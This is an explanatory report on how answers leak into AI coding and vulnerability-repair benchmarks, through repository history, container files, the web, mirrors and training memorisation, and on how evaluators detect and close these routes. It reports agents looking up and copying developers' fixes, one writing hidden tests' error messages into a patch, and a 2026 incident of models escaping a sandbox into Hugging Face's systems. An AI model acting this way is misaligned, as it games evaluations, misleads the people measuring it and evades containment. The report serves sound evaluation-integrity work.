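Removing text can leave several answers that all fit the instructions. SEC-bench Pro tells agents the class of vulnerability but not the particular bug, so they can find a different bug of the same class. On the V8 tasks, GPT-5.5 produced a crash in 58 cases, but only 49 of these came from the intended vulnerability. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 42 crashes, 23 of them from the intended vulnerability. Lee and colleagues suggest that weaker agents follow the detailed instructions less closely. The sparse instructions in SEC-bench Pro probably contribute to these mismatches as well, since an agent that finds another real bug has no description to check it against.

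In a patching task, the missing information is more often what the program should do after the repair. A sanitizer report shows that a certain memory access must not happen, but not whether the program should reject the input, correct it or return an empty result. Aleithan's edited SWE-bench reports had this problem. An agent that fails such a task may have understood the bug but chosen a reasonable behaviour other than the one the tests require.

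CyberGym's filter addresses a related problem by excluding commit messages that are too vague. Wang and colleagues reviewed 150 accepted messages and found that six lacked the information needed to locate the vulnerability. They also found ten rejected messages that the filter should have accepted.

### How the form of the input moves scores

Two benchmarks that both remove the patch can still produce very different scores if their other material differs. Le and colleagues tested this on 112 known bugs from 84 projects, with 62 in Go programs, 25 in C or C++ and 25 in Rust. The bug descriptions come from public issues and security advisories, and the researchers added a sanitizer report for the C and C++ bugs.

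Every bug also has a PoC, a set of existing tests and at least one test from the developers. Le and colleagues included a bug only if the program compiled with the developers' patch, no longer crashed on the PoC and passed all the tests. They left out bugs whose fix commit did not add or change a test. The agent never receives the developers' patch, and by default it sees a repository with a single commit and no earlier or later history.

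Le and colleagues had an agent using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0 try to repair the Go bugs and the C and C++ bugs, with and without access to the PoC. For each set of bugs, they counted how many patches stopped the crash and how many passed the developer's test. The Go PoCs are short programs that call the vulnerable code, so the agent can read them, while the C and C++ PoCs are mostly data files that mean little to a reader.

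| Bugs and PoC | Patch stops the crash | Patch passes the developer's test |
|---|---|---|
| Go, no PoC | 69.4% | 41.9% |
| Go, readable PoC | 95.2% | 48.4% |
| C and C++, no PoC | 92.0% | 36.0% |
| C and C++, data file as PoC | 92.0% | 36.0% |

The readable PoC raised the number of Go patches that stopped the crash from 43 to 59 out of 62, but the number that passed the developer's test rose only from 26 to 30. The harness uses the same PoC to check for the crash, so an agent that can read it knows exactly which case its patch will face and can handle that case without repairing the problem as the developers intended. The increase in stopped crashes is therefore mostly an improvement in passing the crash check rather than in repairing the bug.

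Le and colleagues conclude that the form of a PoC matters more than whether the agent has one. The Go result supports the claim that a readable PoC helps, but the contrast with C and C++ is less convincing. Without a PoC, the agent had already stopped the crash in 23 of the 25 C and C++ bugs, so a PoC could have added at most two successes. The agent also had a sanitizer report for those bugs, which may have given it the information a PoC would have added. Because the two kinds of PoC come from different languages, the experiment cannot separate the effect of form from that of language. Giving the agent a readable PoC and an unreadable one for the same bug would be a better test.

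Le and colleagues also found that text with no information about the bug can matter just as much. They ran the agent on all 112 bugs with and without instructions for compiling and testing the program. With the instructions, the share of C and C++ patches that stopped the crash rose from 72.0% to 92.0%, while the share for Go and Rust hardly changed. C and C++ projects have no standard way to compile a program, so an agent without instructions may be unable to check its own work. Deleting such instructions while cleaning up a report could lower the C and C++ score by 20 points without removing any of the fix.

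### The same bugs with and without the patch

The most direct way to measure a leak is to give an agent the same reports twice, once with the patches and once without. Lee and colleagues had both versions for SEC-bench, but their paper doesn't report a score with the patches left in or how many of the 200 reports they had to edit. Readers therefore can't tell how much distortion their careful inspection prevented.

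For ordinary bugs, the closest test is Aleithan's rerun of SWE-bench tasks without the leaked text. It used an older agent and one new attempt at each task, so it is a poor basis for estimating how removing such text would affect results for current agents or on vulnerability tasks.

CyberGym tests agents on the same bugs with and without the fix. Level 3 gives the agent everything it has at Level 2, plus the developers' patch and the repaired code. The agent has to write a PoC at both levels, so it cannot submit the patch as its answer. The difference in results between the levels therefore measures how much a patch helps the agent understand a vulnerability. In a patching benchmark, an agent can submit a leaked patch without understanding the vulnerability at all.

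A proper test on SEC-bench would need several runs with each version of the reports. When Lee and colleagues ran one combination of agent and model five times, the success rate averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 7.9 percentage points, so two single runs could easily differ by ten points even if deleting the patches had no effect.

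## Fixes the agent can reach while it works

Deleting the fix from a bug report doesn't remove other copies of it. An agent normally works in a container, an isolated environment that holds the project's code, its repository, and its build and test tools. The harness starts each container from an image, a template that the benchmark's builders prepare once and other evaluators download and reuse. An agent with a shell can look up the fix if the builders left it anywhere in the image or if the container has internet access.

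### Commits made after the bug

Most projects in these benchmarks keep their history in a program called Git. Each commit records which commit came before it, and branches and tags are names for particular commits. A copy of a repository normally includes every commit up to the day it was copied. To recreate a bug from 2019, a builder copies today's repository and has Git restore the files to their state just before the fix. The later commits stay in the repository, because Git lets developers move between versions without losing any of them.

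Epoch AI, a research group that tests new models, described SWE-bench's scripts in an article about shrinking the benchmark's images. For a typical Django task, the scripts copied the whole project and its history, reset the files to the right commit and removed the link to the original GitHub repository. The history took up 291 of the 330 megabytes that this step added to the image. Epoch AI noted that tags on later releases still led to later commits, and that a model might even recover commits with no name attached to them. It thought this was unlikely to be a problem with the models of the time but could become one.

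Later in 2025, researchers at Meta reported on SWE-bench's GitHub page that models had started looking up fixes in a repository's later commits. In one run, Claude 4 Sonnet was repairing a bug in pytest, a testing tool for Python. It searched the repository's full log, found that a later version had already fixed the bug, and set out to apply the same fix. SWE-bench's maintainers replied that they had believed their scripts hid later commits, and that only recent models had begun to look for them. One maintainer estimated from a quick, preliminary search that the loophole had affected a tiny fraction of runs. There was no automatic way yet to check the stored trajectories.

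A later check also suggested that the problem was small for models of that period. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards institute NIST, searched its own SWE-bench Verified logs for the same behaviour. It found that Claude Opus 4 had sometimes viewed later commits, including one that changed the tests for the bug it was working on, but found no run in which the model had viewed the fix.

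The maintainers repaired the scripts in 2025 so that new images would not contain later commits, and did more clean-up in early 2026. According to Le and colleagues, the scripts for Python tasks now remove the tags and the link to GitHub, erase Git's record of where branches used to point, and delete commits that nothing points to any more. All of these steps are necessary because a later commit remains readable as long as anything in the repository leads to it.

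A repair to the scripts does not change images that people have already built. Jain mentions that Cursor had stored its SWE-bench images before the repair, so agents in its 2026 runs could still read the later commits. The repair also did not cover tasks in other programming languages. For *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) assembled 350 tasks in eight languages from two existing benchmarks. They found later commits still accessible in some of the environments from SWE-bench Multilingual and removed those commits before running any agents.

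SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks, had the same fault. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, found later commits in its public containers and estimated that these raised the affected models' pass rates by up to 6.9%. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, also saw agents use these commits. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the original setup reset the files but removed none of the history. CAIS published a repaired version of the tasks, but warned that the official images in Harbor, a framework for running such benchmarks, might still have the fault. An evaluator who downloads SWE-bench Pro may therefore get either version, and cannot tell which from the name.

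A 2026 conference talk that discussed DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark from the company DataCurve, raised the same weakness. A summary published by AI Engineer lists fixes left in the repository's history among the problems of benchmarks built from public pull requests. It adds that it is hard to tell a retrieved fix from real engineering work by the final test result alone.

### An answer from before the bug

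Removing every later commit leaves the older ones, which can also contain the answer. Le and colleagues show this with a bug in bluemonday, a library for the Go programming language that strips dangerous code out of web pages. The bug lay in how the library converted element names to lower case before comparing them. The bug report described it as a regression, the return of a fault the developers had dealt with before, and included the number of the earlier issue.

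The researchers gave the task to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, and left the project's full history in place. Before editing anything, the agent searched the history for the earlier issue's number and found a commit that made exactly the change the developers would later make for the new bug. The agent's patch followed that commit almost line for line, and its final message referred to "the fix pattern used before". The patch passed both the PoC and the developer's test.

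To prevent this, Le and colleagues' usual harness deletes the history and starts a new repository with a single commit containing the buggy code. Jain and CAIS do the same. *VulnBump* (2026), a benchmark in which agents replace vulnerable versions of a project's dependencies, gets the same result by downloading only the commit it needs, without tags or a link to the original repository.

Other evaluators keep the older commits on purpose. Epoch AI argues that a model should have a project's past commits because a human developer would. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes its current setup, which removes only the history after the original issue. Developers read old commits to learn why someone wrote a line or which change introduced a fault. Le and colleagues themselves call the agent's search in the bluemonday case a reasonable way to investigate a regression.

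This is a good argument for keeping commits from before the bug, but it does not apply to later ones. As CAISI points out, no developer working on the bug at the time could have read its future fix. The bluemonday agent used only information that a maintainer would also have had, and it still had to recognise that the old change suited the new bug. Whether that counts as a legitimate success depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure, as it does with fixes suggested in a bug report. Nobody appears to have counted how many benchmark tasks have such a close precedent in their own history, so it is unclear how much an evaluator risks by keeping the earlier commits.

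A project's tests may depend on its commit history, so they could fail in a single-commit repository. Jain therefore restores the original history when the harness grades the patch, after the agent has finished.

*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes another approach, banning certain history commands. Where an agent's settings cannot disable these commands, the researchers search its trajectory afterwards and mark a successful run as failed if either of two commands appears. This is worse than removing the later commits, because it fails agents that read only old commits for an ordinary reason and misses those that reach the fix by a method not on the list.

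### Files left in the container

A harness has to store the gold patch or the hidden tests so it can check a task. In an early version of their harness, Le and colleagues kept them in the same directory as the instructions for building and testing the program. They told the agent to look in this directory when it needed the instructions, and ran it with full administrator rights to avoid permission errors when it installed software.

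Le and colleagues later recreated this setup with a bug that crashed the debugger included with PHP, a programming language used for websites. The agent's first six actions all involved the directory. It found the location of the developers' fix in a configuration file, then submitted an identical patch. Any agent that could read the directory could have done the same, even without administrator rights. Le and colleagues report that this kind of mistake can affect about 5% of the cases in a full run of their 112 bugs. Even that small share can matter, because models on a leaderboard are often only a few percentage points apart.

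Evaluators at CAISI made a similar mistake with Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions in which the agent must find a secret string. They discovered that agents had found one of the strings in a configuration file that the evaluators had not meant them to read.

The remedy is to store the agent's files and the grader's files separately. Le and colleagues now run the agent without administrator rights and copy only the files it may see into its container. The fix, the developer's test and any reference to the fix commit are available only in a separate grading container. Lee and colleagues similarly put the vulnerable and repaired code in different images in SEC-bench Pro.

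Hiding a file in the agent's own container is weaker protection. CAIS moves the original repository history to another location in the same container and restores it for grading. The agent starts with a clean repository of one commit, but the later commits are still on the disk, so the protection works only if the agent doesn't find them.

Even careful separation covers only the files that the builders recognise as a problem. Jain describes a SWE-bench Multilingual task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing structured data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq already installed on the system. The system image was built after the bug was fixed, so this copy worked correctly. The agent concluded that the bug had already been solved and began looking for the published fix instead of working one out.

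The agent could not copy the answer from the installed program, which only revealed that an answer existed. A builder searching the image for patches and tests would have had no reason to remove the program. The mismatch also made the task harder to do honestly, because an agent that trusted the installed program would have found no bug to repair.

### The web

Search engines index public bug reports and security advisories within hours, according to Le and colleagues, and a task description usually includes a function name or an issue number to search for. They tested this with a Go package for reading xz-compressed files, in which one function could be made to read input without limit. They used Claude Code with its default settings, which include tools to search the web and open pages.

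After reading the bug report, the agent made four web requests, the last of which opened the developers' fix commit. Eleven turns later it completed a patch that passed the PoC and the developer's test. In its final message, the agent gave the address of the page it had copied from and said it had followed the same approach. The harness had given it no instruction against looking things up. A grader that only runs tests would still have recorded a normal success.

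Le and colleagues warn that switching off the agent's web tools is not enough. An agent with a shell can still download pages with ordinary system programs, so the evaluator also has to restrict the container's network connection.

Evaluators may hesitate to block internet access because agents can need it to install the packages their tasks require. NIST's CAISI allowed access during SWE-bench Verified for this reason at the time. It then used language models to search the logs of five models, each of which had attempted 498 tasks, and had people check every successful case. OpenAI's o3 had solved two tasks by reading a newer version of the code. In some runs it went to the project's GitHub page, and in others it used a package manager to download the latest release and read the source.

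On Cybench, GPT-5 solved three challenges and o3 solved one using walkthroughs posted after the original competitions. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman found successes of this kind in 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified logs and 0.3% of Cybench logs. They describe both figures as lower bounds because their tool may have missed cases. The figures also come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and Jain found web lookups in more than half of one 2026 model's runs on SWE-bench Pro.

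Agents can also find the benchmark online. Builders publish their tasks for others to use, and other people copy the data to new sites. Jain reports that one agent found a mirror of SWE-bench that displayed the hidden tests and the gold patch. Another obtained the hidden tests and wrote the exact error message they required into its patch. CAISI's *Background* cites a Scale AI experiment on models with search tools. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. Those models were answering questions rather than repairing programs, so the figure is weak evidence of how much mirrors affect bug-fixing scores.

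#### Blocking some sites or nearly all of them

Some evaluators block only the sites where they expect to find the fix. CAIS blocks five GitHub addresses. *VulnBump* also blocks three services that provide copies of GitHub files and parts of the website of Snyk, a security company that publishes information on vulnerabilities. But two of its projects need GitHub during setup, so for those it restricts only the agent's web tool and leaves the container's connection to GitHub open.

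Such a list has to name every site with a copy of the fix, and popular programs have copies in many places. CAIS acknowledges that its measures may not be comprehensive. An allow-list instead blocks everything except the sites it names. Jain uses one that permits only package registries, the sites from which package managers download libraries.

Jain calls this a "best-effort" control, and o3's behaviour in NIST's logs is one reason for caution. Many of the programs in these benchmarks, including Django and pytest, are themselves packages, so a registry that supplies the libraries for a Django task can also supply the latest version of Django, which contains the fix. An allow-list for packages therefore blocks access to the bug discussion and the fix commit but may still let the agent download the repaired code.

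Installing all the required software beforehand and then cutting the network connection prevents the agent from downloading the fix. Zheng and colleagues block all outside traffic except the connection to the language model, which usually runs on another company's computers. Epoch AI allows no network access on SWE-bench Verified. It leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its systems, some because their tests need a network connection. It expects this to have a negligible effect on scores.

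Agents without web access may also miss legitimate context, because bug reports sometimes link to images or related discussions. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* acknowledges this drawback but treats the risk of leaks as more important.

How much internet access agents should have depends on the kind of task. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that agents mostly used the internet to install packages, which evaluators can do for them in advance. CAISI has therefore decided to run coding evaluations fully offline. In security evaluations, agents also read software documentation and used a public database of factored numbers to solve cryptography challenges. For these evaluations, CAISI allows package installation and access to a short list of approved sites. Agents in *VulnBump* need access to a package registry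 because the task requires them to install newer versions of vulnerable libraries.

Evaluators can also tell agents not to look up solutions. CAISI found that its Cybench instructions did not forbid walkthroughs, and has since made its rules clearer. It also recommends checking whether agents obey the rules. Otherwise, a model that ignores them can score higher than an equally capable model that follows them, so the benchmark partly measures obedience.

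### Why closing one route is not enough

Each route can lead to another. In the PHP case, the configuration file contained the identifier of the fix commit and the address of the bug report. If the researchers had deleted the patch but kept that file, an agent with internet access would have known which page to open. The jq agent had no patch in its container, but the installed program gave it a reason to search for one. An agent can also download a repository's history again if the evaluator deletes the local copy but leaves the network open, or read the local copy if the evaluator only cuts the network.

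The company Superconductor tested agents on ten pull requests from its own codebase, and its figures show them using several routes to the fix on the same tasks. Superconductor sells software for working with coding agents and offers to build benchmarks from its customers' pull requests, so it has a commercial interest in showing that such benchmarks need careful preparation. In *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, Rajendhran describes how the company noticed a patch that looked suspiciously like the original and then audited the logs of all 339 attempts.

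Every agent used Git, which is normal, but in 49 attempts (14%) the agent retrieved the original solution. It reused the solution directly in 32 of these and relied on it without copying it in the other 17. In 12 of the 49 attempts, ten of them by Grok 4.5, the agent used GitHub's search or other lookup tools. In the other 37, it found the solution in the local history or by fetching the branch that contained it. Blocking only GitHub's lookup tools would have missed these 37 attempts, and cleaning only the local history would not have stopped an agent from searching GitHub.

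Superconductor deleted everything in the repository that led to later commits, kept the earlier history, and blocked GitHub. When it ran the agents again, it found no sign of the original solutions in their logs, and only two agents had tried to download the missing history. Grok 4.5 at its highest effort setting dropped from first place to eighth.

The ranking is weak evidence about these models in general. It rests on ten tasks from one company, so chance may explain some of the changes in rank. The 14% share is also specific to this setup, where agents could reach the company's GitHub account. The count is better evidence of what agents do when they have several ways to reach a fix.

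Jain likewise combines a single-commit repository with a network that allows only package downloads. This kind of setup is called a sealed harness, although access to package registries leaves this one partly open. Zheng and colleagues remove only the later commits but allow no package downloads. This keeps the earlier history that developers normally use and closes the registry route that o3 took.

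A sealed harness also works only if the agent can't break out of its container. In July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Rajendhran describes this as an attempt to get the benchmark's solutions. The independent evaluator METR, which investigated the incident in August 2026, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. On either account, blocking the network did not keep the agents inside. This is an extreme case involving models with strong hacking abilities. The agents in the bluemonday, PHP and xz cases used only access they had been given.

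### What 13 benchmarks leave open

Le and colleagues surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets used to evaluate vulnerability repair. Three are collections of records or code samples without a repository, so they have no history to leak unless someone adds it. Six of the other ten keep the full history, including the fix commit.

Five of the ten are used with language models: SWE-bench, SEC-bench, MultiSWE-bench, PatchAgent and Agentless. MultiSWE-bench has bug reports for programs in six programming languages, PatchAgent repairs C and C++ programs, and Agentless is a repair tool that runs on SWE-bench's tasks.

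| Benchmark or tool | Repository history | Internet access |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Python tasks | Cleaned in several steps | Left to whoever runs the agent |
| SWE-bench, other languages | Only the link to the original repository removed | Left to whoever runs the agent |
| MultiSWE-bench | Full | Left to whoever runs the agent |
| Agentless | Partly cleaned | No web tools, but no network block |
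| PatchAgent | Removed from one copy of the code, kept in another | No web tools, but no network block |
| SEC-bench | Full | Outbound connections allowed |

None of the 13 blocks the network itself. PatchAgent comes closest to a closed environment because its agent has only three tools and no shell. But one of them reads from a copy of the code that still includes its history, so Le and colleagues consider that history partly exposed.

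The remaining five are older benchmarks for automatic repair tools that do not use language models, and four of them keep the full history. The history did no harm while the tools only edited code and ran tests, but it becomes a problem when researchers reuse the bugs to test agents. ARVO is one of the four, although a benchmark that takes bugs from it, as CyberGym does, can provide the code without its history.

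SEC-bench's builders deleted patches from the bug reports by hand. According to the survey, however, the repository given to the agent still contained the fix commit, and the agent's container could connect to the internet.

The survey records what agents could have reached, not what they did. Nobody appears to have published a count of SEC-bench patches copied from the history or the web. The best agent in the original SEC-bench results repaired only about a third of the vulnerabilities. That score would probably have been much higher if agents had routinely looked up the fix, so access to the history and the web may have had little effect on those early results. Later models look for existing fixes more often, so the same may not hold for them.

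Lee and colleagues do not appear to have announced a change to SEC-bench's history or network settings since the survey came out in October 2026. Their newer SEC-bench Pro keeps the repaired program in a separate image, but this does not prevent an agent from reading later commits in the vulnerable program's image or going online. Anyone using either benchmark should check its history and network settings before running an agent.

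Evaluators often cannot tell from a benchmark's documentation how others ran it. CAISI found no clear recommended setting for internet access in the SWE-bench Verified documentation, and learned that other groups had run the benchmark without it only by reading their published trajectories. Two groups can therefore publish scores for the same model and tasks when only one of them allowed the model to look up the answers. Le and colleagues propose that evaluators report, with every published result, which tools the agent had, how much of the network it could reach, and what they removed from the repository.

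## Fixes remembered from training

A model that learned a fix in training may still be able to reproduce it after an evaluator strips the repository's history, hides the grader's files and cuts the network connection, because none of these steps changes the model's weights. Models can often reproduce text and code that appeared many times in their training data.

### How a fix enters the training data

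A model can learn a fix without seeing the fix commit. Dataset builders usually copy repositories as they stand on a recent date, so that models learn current code, and the copied files already include older fixes. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared six bug-fixing benchmarks with The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training, which ends in September 2023. The Stack v2 contains all 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified and 78.9% of that benchmark's patches. For the other five benchmarks, it contains between 62.4% and 78.0% of the patches.

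Popular code also exists in many copies, and models memorise repeated passages more easily. Wu and colleagues found that about 3% of the patches in the Python benchmarks and 10% in the Java ones appeared in The Stack v2 even though the original projects had since removed or rewritten them. They attribute this to old versions of the code in other people's repositories.

A model can also learn about a fix from text written about it. Release notes list what changed in each version, security advisories describe vulnerabilities and often link to the repair, and programmers write blog posts about both. OpenAI reports that in one Django task, GPT-5.2's reasoning drew on release notes for a parameter that the task didn't mention. The benchmark's own files, and copies of them online, contain the bug report together with the gold patch and the tests.

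Benchmark files are the easiest of these sources to keep out of training. OpenAI advises benchmark builders to password-protect them, and model developers to filter training data strictly for canary strings, unique markers that identify a file as test material. But a canary string in SWE-bench's files doesn't keep Django's source code out of training. A developer could exclude Django as well, but the model would then have less training on a framework that many programmers use.

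If the training data is public, researchers can search it. *VulKey* (2026), a repair tool built on the open model StarCoder, used StarCoder's official search tool and found 13 of its 435 test samples in the training data. VulKey repaired only two of the 13. The search looked for the vulnerable input code, so the low count is weak evidence about how many of the fixes were in the data.

The companies behind the leading models don't publish their training data, so researchers have to infer what a model was trained on from its behavior. They have asked models about the tasks, set problems that should be impossible without prior knowledge, and compared results on bugs from before and after the knowledge cutoff.

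### Asking a model what it remembers

In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in SWE-bench Verified, with up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5 had the task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests, and could change its approach after each answer. Another model judged how much new information about the task each answer contained and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". A second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in the cases rated "strong", and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

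Gemini 3 Flash could have produced the username patch by remembering Grosse's report, which already contained the corrected pattern. But it also gave the exact line numbers of the change, which suggests it remembered the patch itself.

GPT-5.2 received part of the description of another Django bug, in which the login code queried the database needlessly when it had no username. The model named the right file and method and gave the developers' new check word for word. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the check before a step that looks for the username under another name, while the developers put it after that step. GPT-5.2's version would reject some valid logins.

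Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a comment and the four lines of code below it from Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The gold patch deletes these lines and adds nothing. They were in Astropy's source before the fix, so any agent working on the task can read them. The answer shows that the model had memorised Astropy's code, and perhaps which part of it the fix changed, but it is weaker evidence of a memorised fix than the other two answers.

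OpenAI concludes that every model it tested had seen at least some of the tasks or solutions in training. Its audit gives selected examples but doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks showed strong contamination. Even with that number, it would be hard to work out the effect on scores. A questioner that has the answer and 15 turns may draw out details that the model would never use in a normal run. A model may also benefit from training data that it can't recite on request.

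The same procedure found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, where no model produced a complete gold patch. OpenAI therefore recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

### Naming the faulty file without the code

A model that can't see a project's code should often fail to name the file that contains a bug. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic the text of an issue and the name of the project, and asked which file to change. They counted an answer as correct if it matched any file in the gold patch. Because some issues mention a file, they also scored the models on only the issues with no file paths or import statements.

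| Source of the issues | Correct, all reports | Correct, reports without paths |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60–76% | 50–70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 57–71% | 50–65% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 43–59% | 31–50% |
| Seven other well-known Python projects | 46–56% | 31–47% |

The ranges come from the study's charts and run from the weakest model to the strongest. The study's summary gives the best result on other projects as 53%, but the chart shows 56%. OpenAI's o3 scored highest on SWE-bench Verified, at 76%.

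In a second test, Liang and colleagues removed the functions that the gold patch changed and asked eight of the models to write them again from the issue and the rest of the file. They measured the share of five-token sequences in the answer that also occurred in the developers' version. Claude Opus 4 had the highest overlap, with 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on the other well-known projects. A bug fix usually leaves most of a function unchanged, so a high overlap may come from remembering the old code.

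In the third test, models received only the lines just before each change. They completed at least one changed section word for word in between 11.7% (o3-mini) and 31.6% (Claude Opus 4) of SWE-bench Verified tasks. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 12.1%. This is the most direct of the three tests, but it has no comparison group, and some changed sections may be short enough to guess.

### Famous projects or memorised tasks

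Perhaps the models have learned these projects well. An experienced Django developer can often guess which file handles logins, and a model that has learned to do the same can use that on new bugs too. That would be a real skill, but it might not carry over to an unfamiliar codebase.

Liang and colleagues included newer issues from the same projects partly to test whether knowledge of the projects explained the high scores. If it did, the models should have done about as well on those issues. But o3's score fell from 76% to 59%, close to the 55% it scored on the other well-known projects. The researchers conclude that models have memorised both particular tasks and the 12 projects in general. Their results support the first conclusion better than the second, since the models had little advantage on SWE-bench's projects once the issues were new.

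Other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Engineers selected SWE-bench Verified partly for clear reports, which should make the file easier to guess. Clearer reports can't explain the high scores on the other SWE-bench tasks, which didn't pass that selection. But projects also add and move files over time, so a model may know an older layout better than the current one. The comparison with other projects is weaker still, because a library such as PyTorch may have many more files.

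Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan ran a similar test in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (December 2025) and reported a much larger gap. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find the files to change for issues in SWE-bench Verified, BeetleBox and SWE-rebench, which adds new tasks regularly. They used 500 BeetleBox issues from five popular Python projects, along with 109 SWE-rebench issues from January 2025 and 50 from September 2025. The models saw only the issue in one setting, and also a list of the project's files in the other.

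| Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result | SWE-bench Verified | BeetleBox | SWE-rebench, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every changed file, issue only | 65.0% | 12.2% | 17.4% |
| At least one changed file, issue only | 72.8% | 43.0% | 34.9% |
| Every changed file, with file list | 76.0% | 21.0% | 43.1% |
| At least one changed file, with file list | 83.6% | 68.6% | 87.2% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues emphasise the first row, where the model did about five times as well on SWE-bench Verified as on BeetleBox. But finding every file is harder when a fix changes several, and the study doesn't adjust for this. The last two rows suggest that the number of files matters. With a file list, the model found at least one correct file slightly more often on SWE-rebench than on SWE-bench Verified but found all of them far less often, probably because SWE-rebench's fixes change more files.

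The second row is a fairer comparison and still shows a large gap, 72.8% against 34.9%. Supplying the file names closes that gap, so much of the model's advantage on SWE-bench Verified came from knowing those names. It could have learned them from the projects' source code without seeing the benchmark. This study is therefore better evidence that the model knew the projects than that it had memorised the tasks.

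However, memorising a project's source code can also mean memorising its fixes. A model that has memorised a recent version of Django's login code has memorised the repaired version, even if the bug report wasn't in its training data.

### Patches that resemble the developers' own

Another approach is to look at the patches that models submit. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this on SEC-bench, which by then had 300 patching tasks. Their similarity score ignores comments and message wording, distinguishes added from removed lines, and accounts for the surrounding program logic. They treated patches that scored above 0.75 out of 1 as memorised. In one example, a patch for the image library OpenEXR added the same check in the same place as the developers' patch, but with a different error message.

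| Model | Patches above 0.75, model alone | Patches above 0.75, as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% |

A model working alone saw only the vulnerable code and some related definitions. An agent could also search the repository, read the crash report and test its patch. Shen and colleagues suggest that this extra context helps the model recall more of what it memorised.

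The similar patches have at least two other explanations. Many vulnerabilities need only a small check in an obvious place, so an agent that understands the bug may write nearly the same patch as the developers. Agents had more information and could test their work, so they should arrive at the developers' solution more often than models working alone. The agents may also have found the fix in the repository's history or online, since Le and colleagues' survey found that both were possible in SEC-bench. If either was possible in this experiment, some of the similar patches could come from runtime leakage. The average of 25% for agents is therefore a poor estimate of training contamination. The 11% for models working alone excludes runtime leakage, but it still includes patches that any competent programmer might have written.

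*AgenticRepair* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion on the same benchmark. None of that tool's 298 patches exactly matched the gold patch, and their lines overlapped by about 12% on average. The paper takes this as a sign that the tool was not reproducing memorised patches. But an exact match is too strict a test, since the OpenEXR patch would fail it, and the average can be low even if some patches are very similar to the gold ones.

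*Benchmark Contamination*, an outside summary of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes how Anthropic checked SWE-bench results for memorisation. A Claude model compared each patch with the gold patch and estimated the probability that it was memorised. It looked for identical code and distinctive comments, and discounted similarities that any competent solver would produce. If a task was flagged for any of the compared models, Anthropic excluded it from every model's score. Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the new model's improvement.

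The method discounts obvious similarities, which addresses a weakness of a fixed threshold, and removes the same tasks for every model, which keeps the comparison fair. It can still miss a model that has memorised the idea behind a fix but writes the code differently. It also relies on one Claude model to judge how much another has memorised.

### Before and after the knowledge cutoff

A model can't have memorised a fix published after its training data ended. If memory raises scores, the model should do better on bugs from before its cutoff than on equally difficult bugs from after it.

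Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku on SEC-bench because the models' early training cutoffs left more recent vulnerabilities to test. For each model, they randomly picked 15 vulnerabilities from before its cutoff and 15 from after it. GPT-4o patched five of the older vulnerabilities and six of the newer ones, while Haiku patched three older and two newer ones. In the reproduction task, GPT-4o succeeded on one older vulnerability, and Haiku succeeded on none.

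Lee and colleagues report a p-value of 0.27 and conclude that the difference was not significant. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the cutoff has no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is meant for matched pairs. The older and newer vulnerabilities are different bugs with no natural pairing, so the test doesn't suit the data well.

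#### What 15 cases on each side can detect

The following calculation is this report's, not Lee and colleagues'. It holds GPT-4o's result after the cutoff fixed at six successes out of 15 and finds how many of the 15 older vulnerabilities the model would have had to patch for the difference to be significant. It uses Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups.

Suppose GPT-4o had patched 13 of the older vulnerabilities, for 19 successes among the 30 cases. If the cutoff made no difference, every way of choosing which 19 of the 30 cases succeed would be equally likely. There are 54,627,300 ways, and the test counts those that put at least 13 successes in the older group:

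- 13 older and 6 newer: 105 × 5,005 = 525,525 ways
- 14 older and 5 newer: 15 × 3,003 = 45,045 ways
- 15 older and 4 newer: 1 × 1,365 = 1,365 ways

The total is 571,935, or 1.05% of all the ways. Doubling this to include equally large differences in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.021. With 12 older successes instead of 13, the total is 2,613,520 of 86,493,225 ways, and the p-value is about 0.060.

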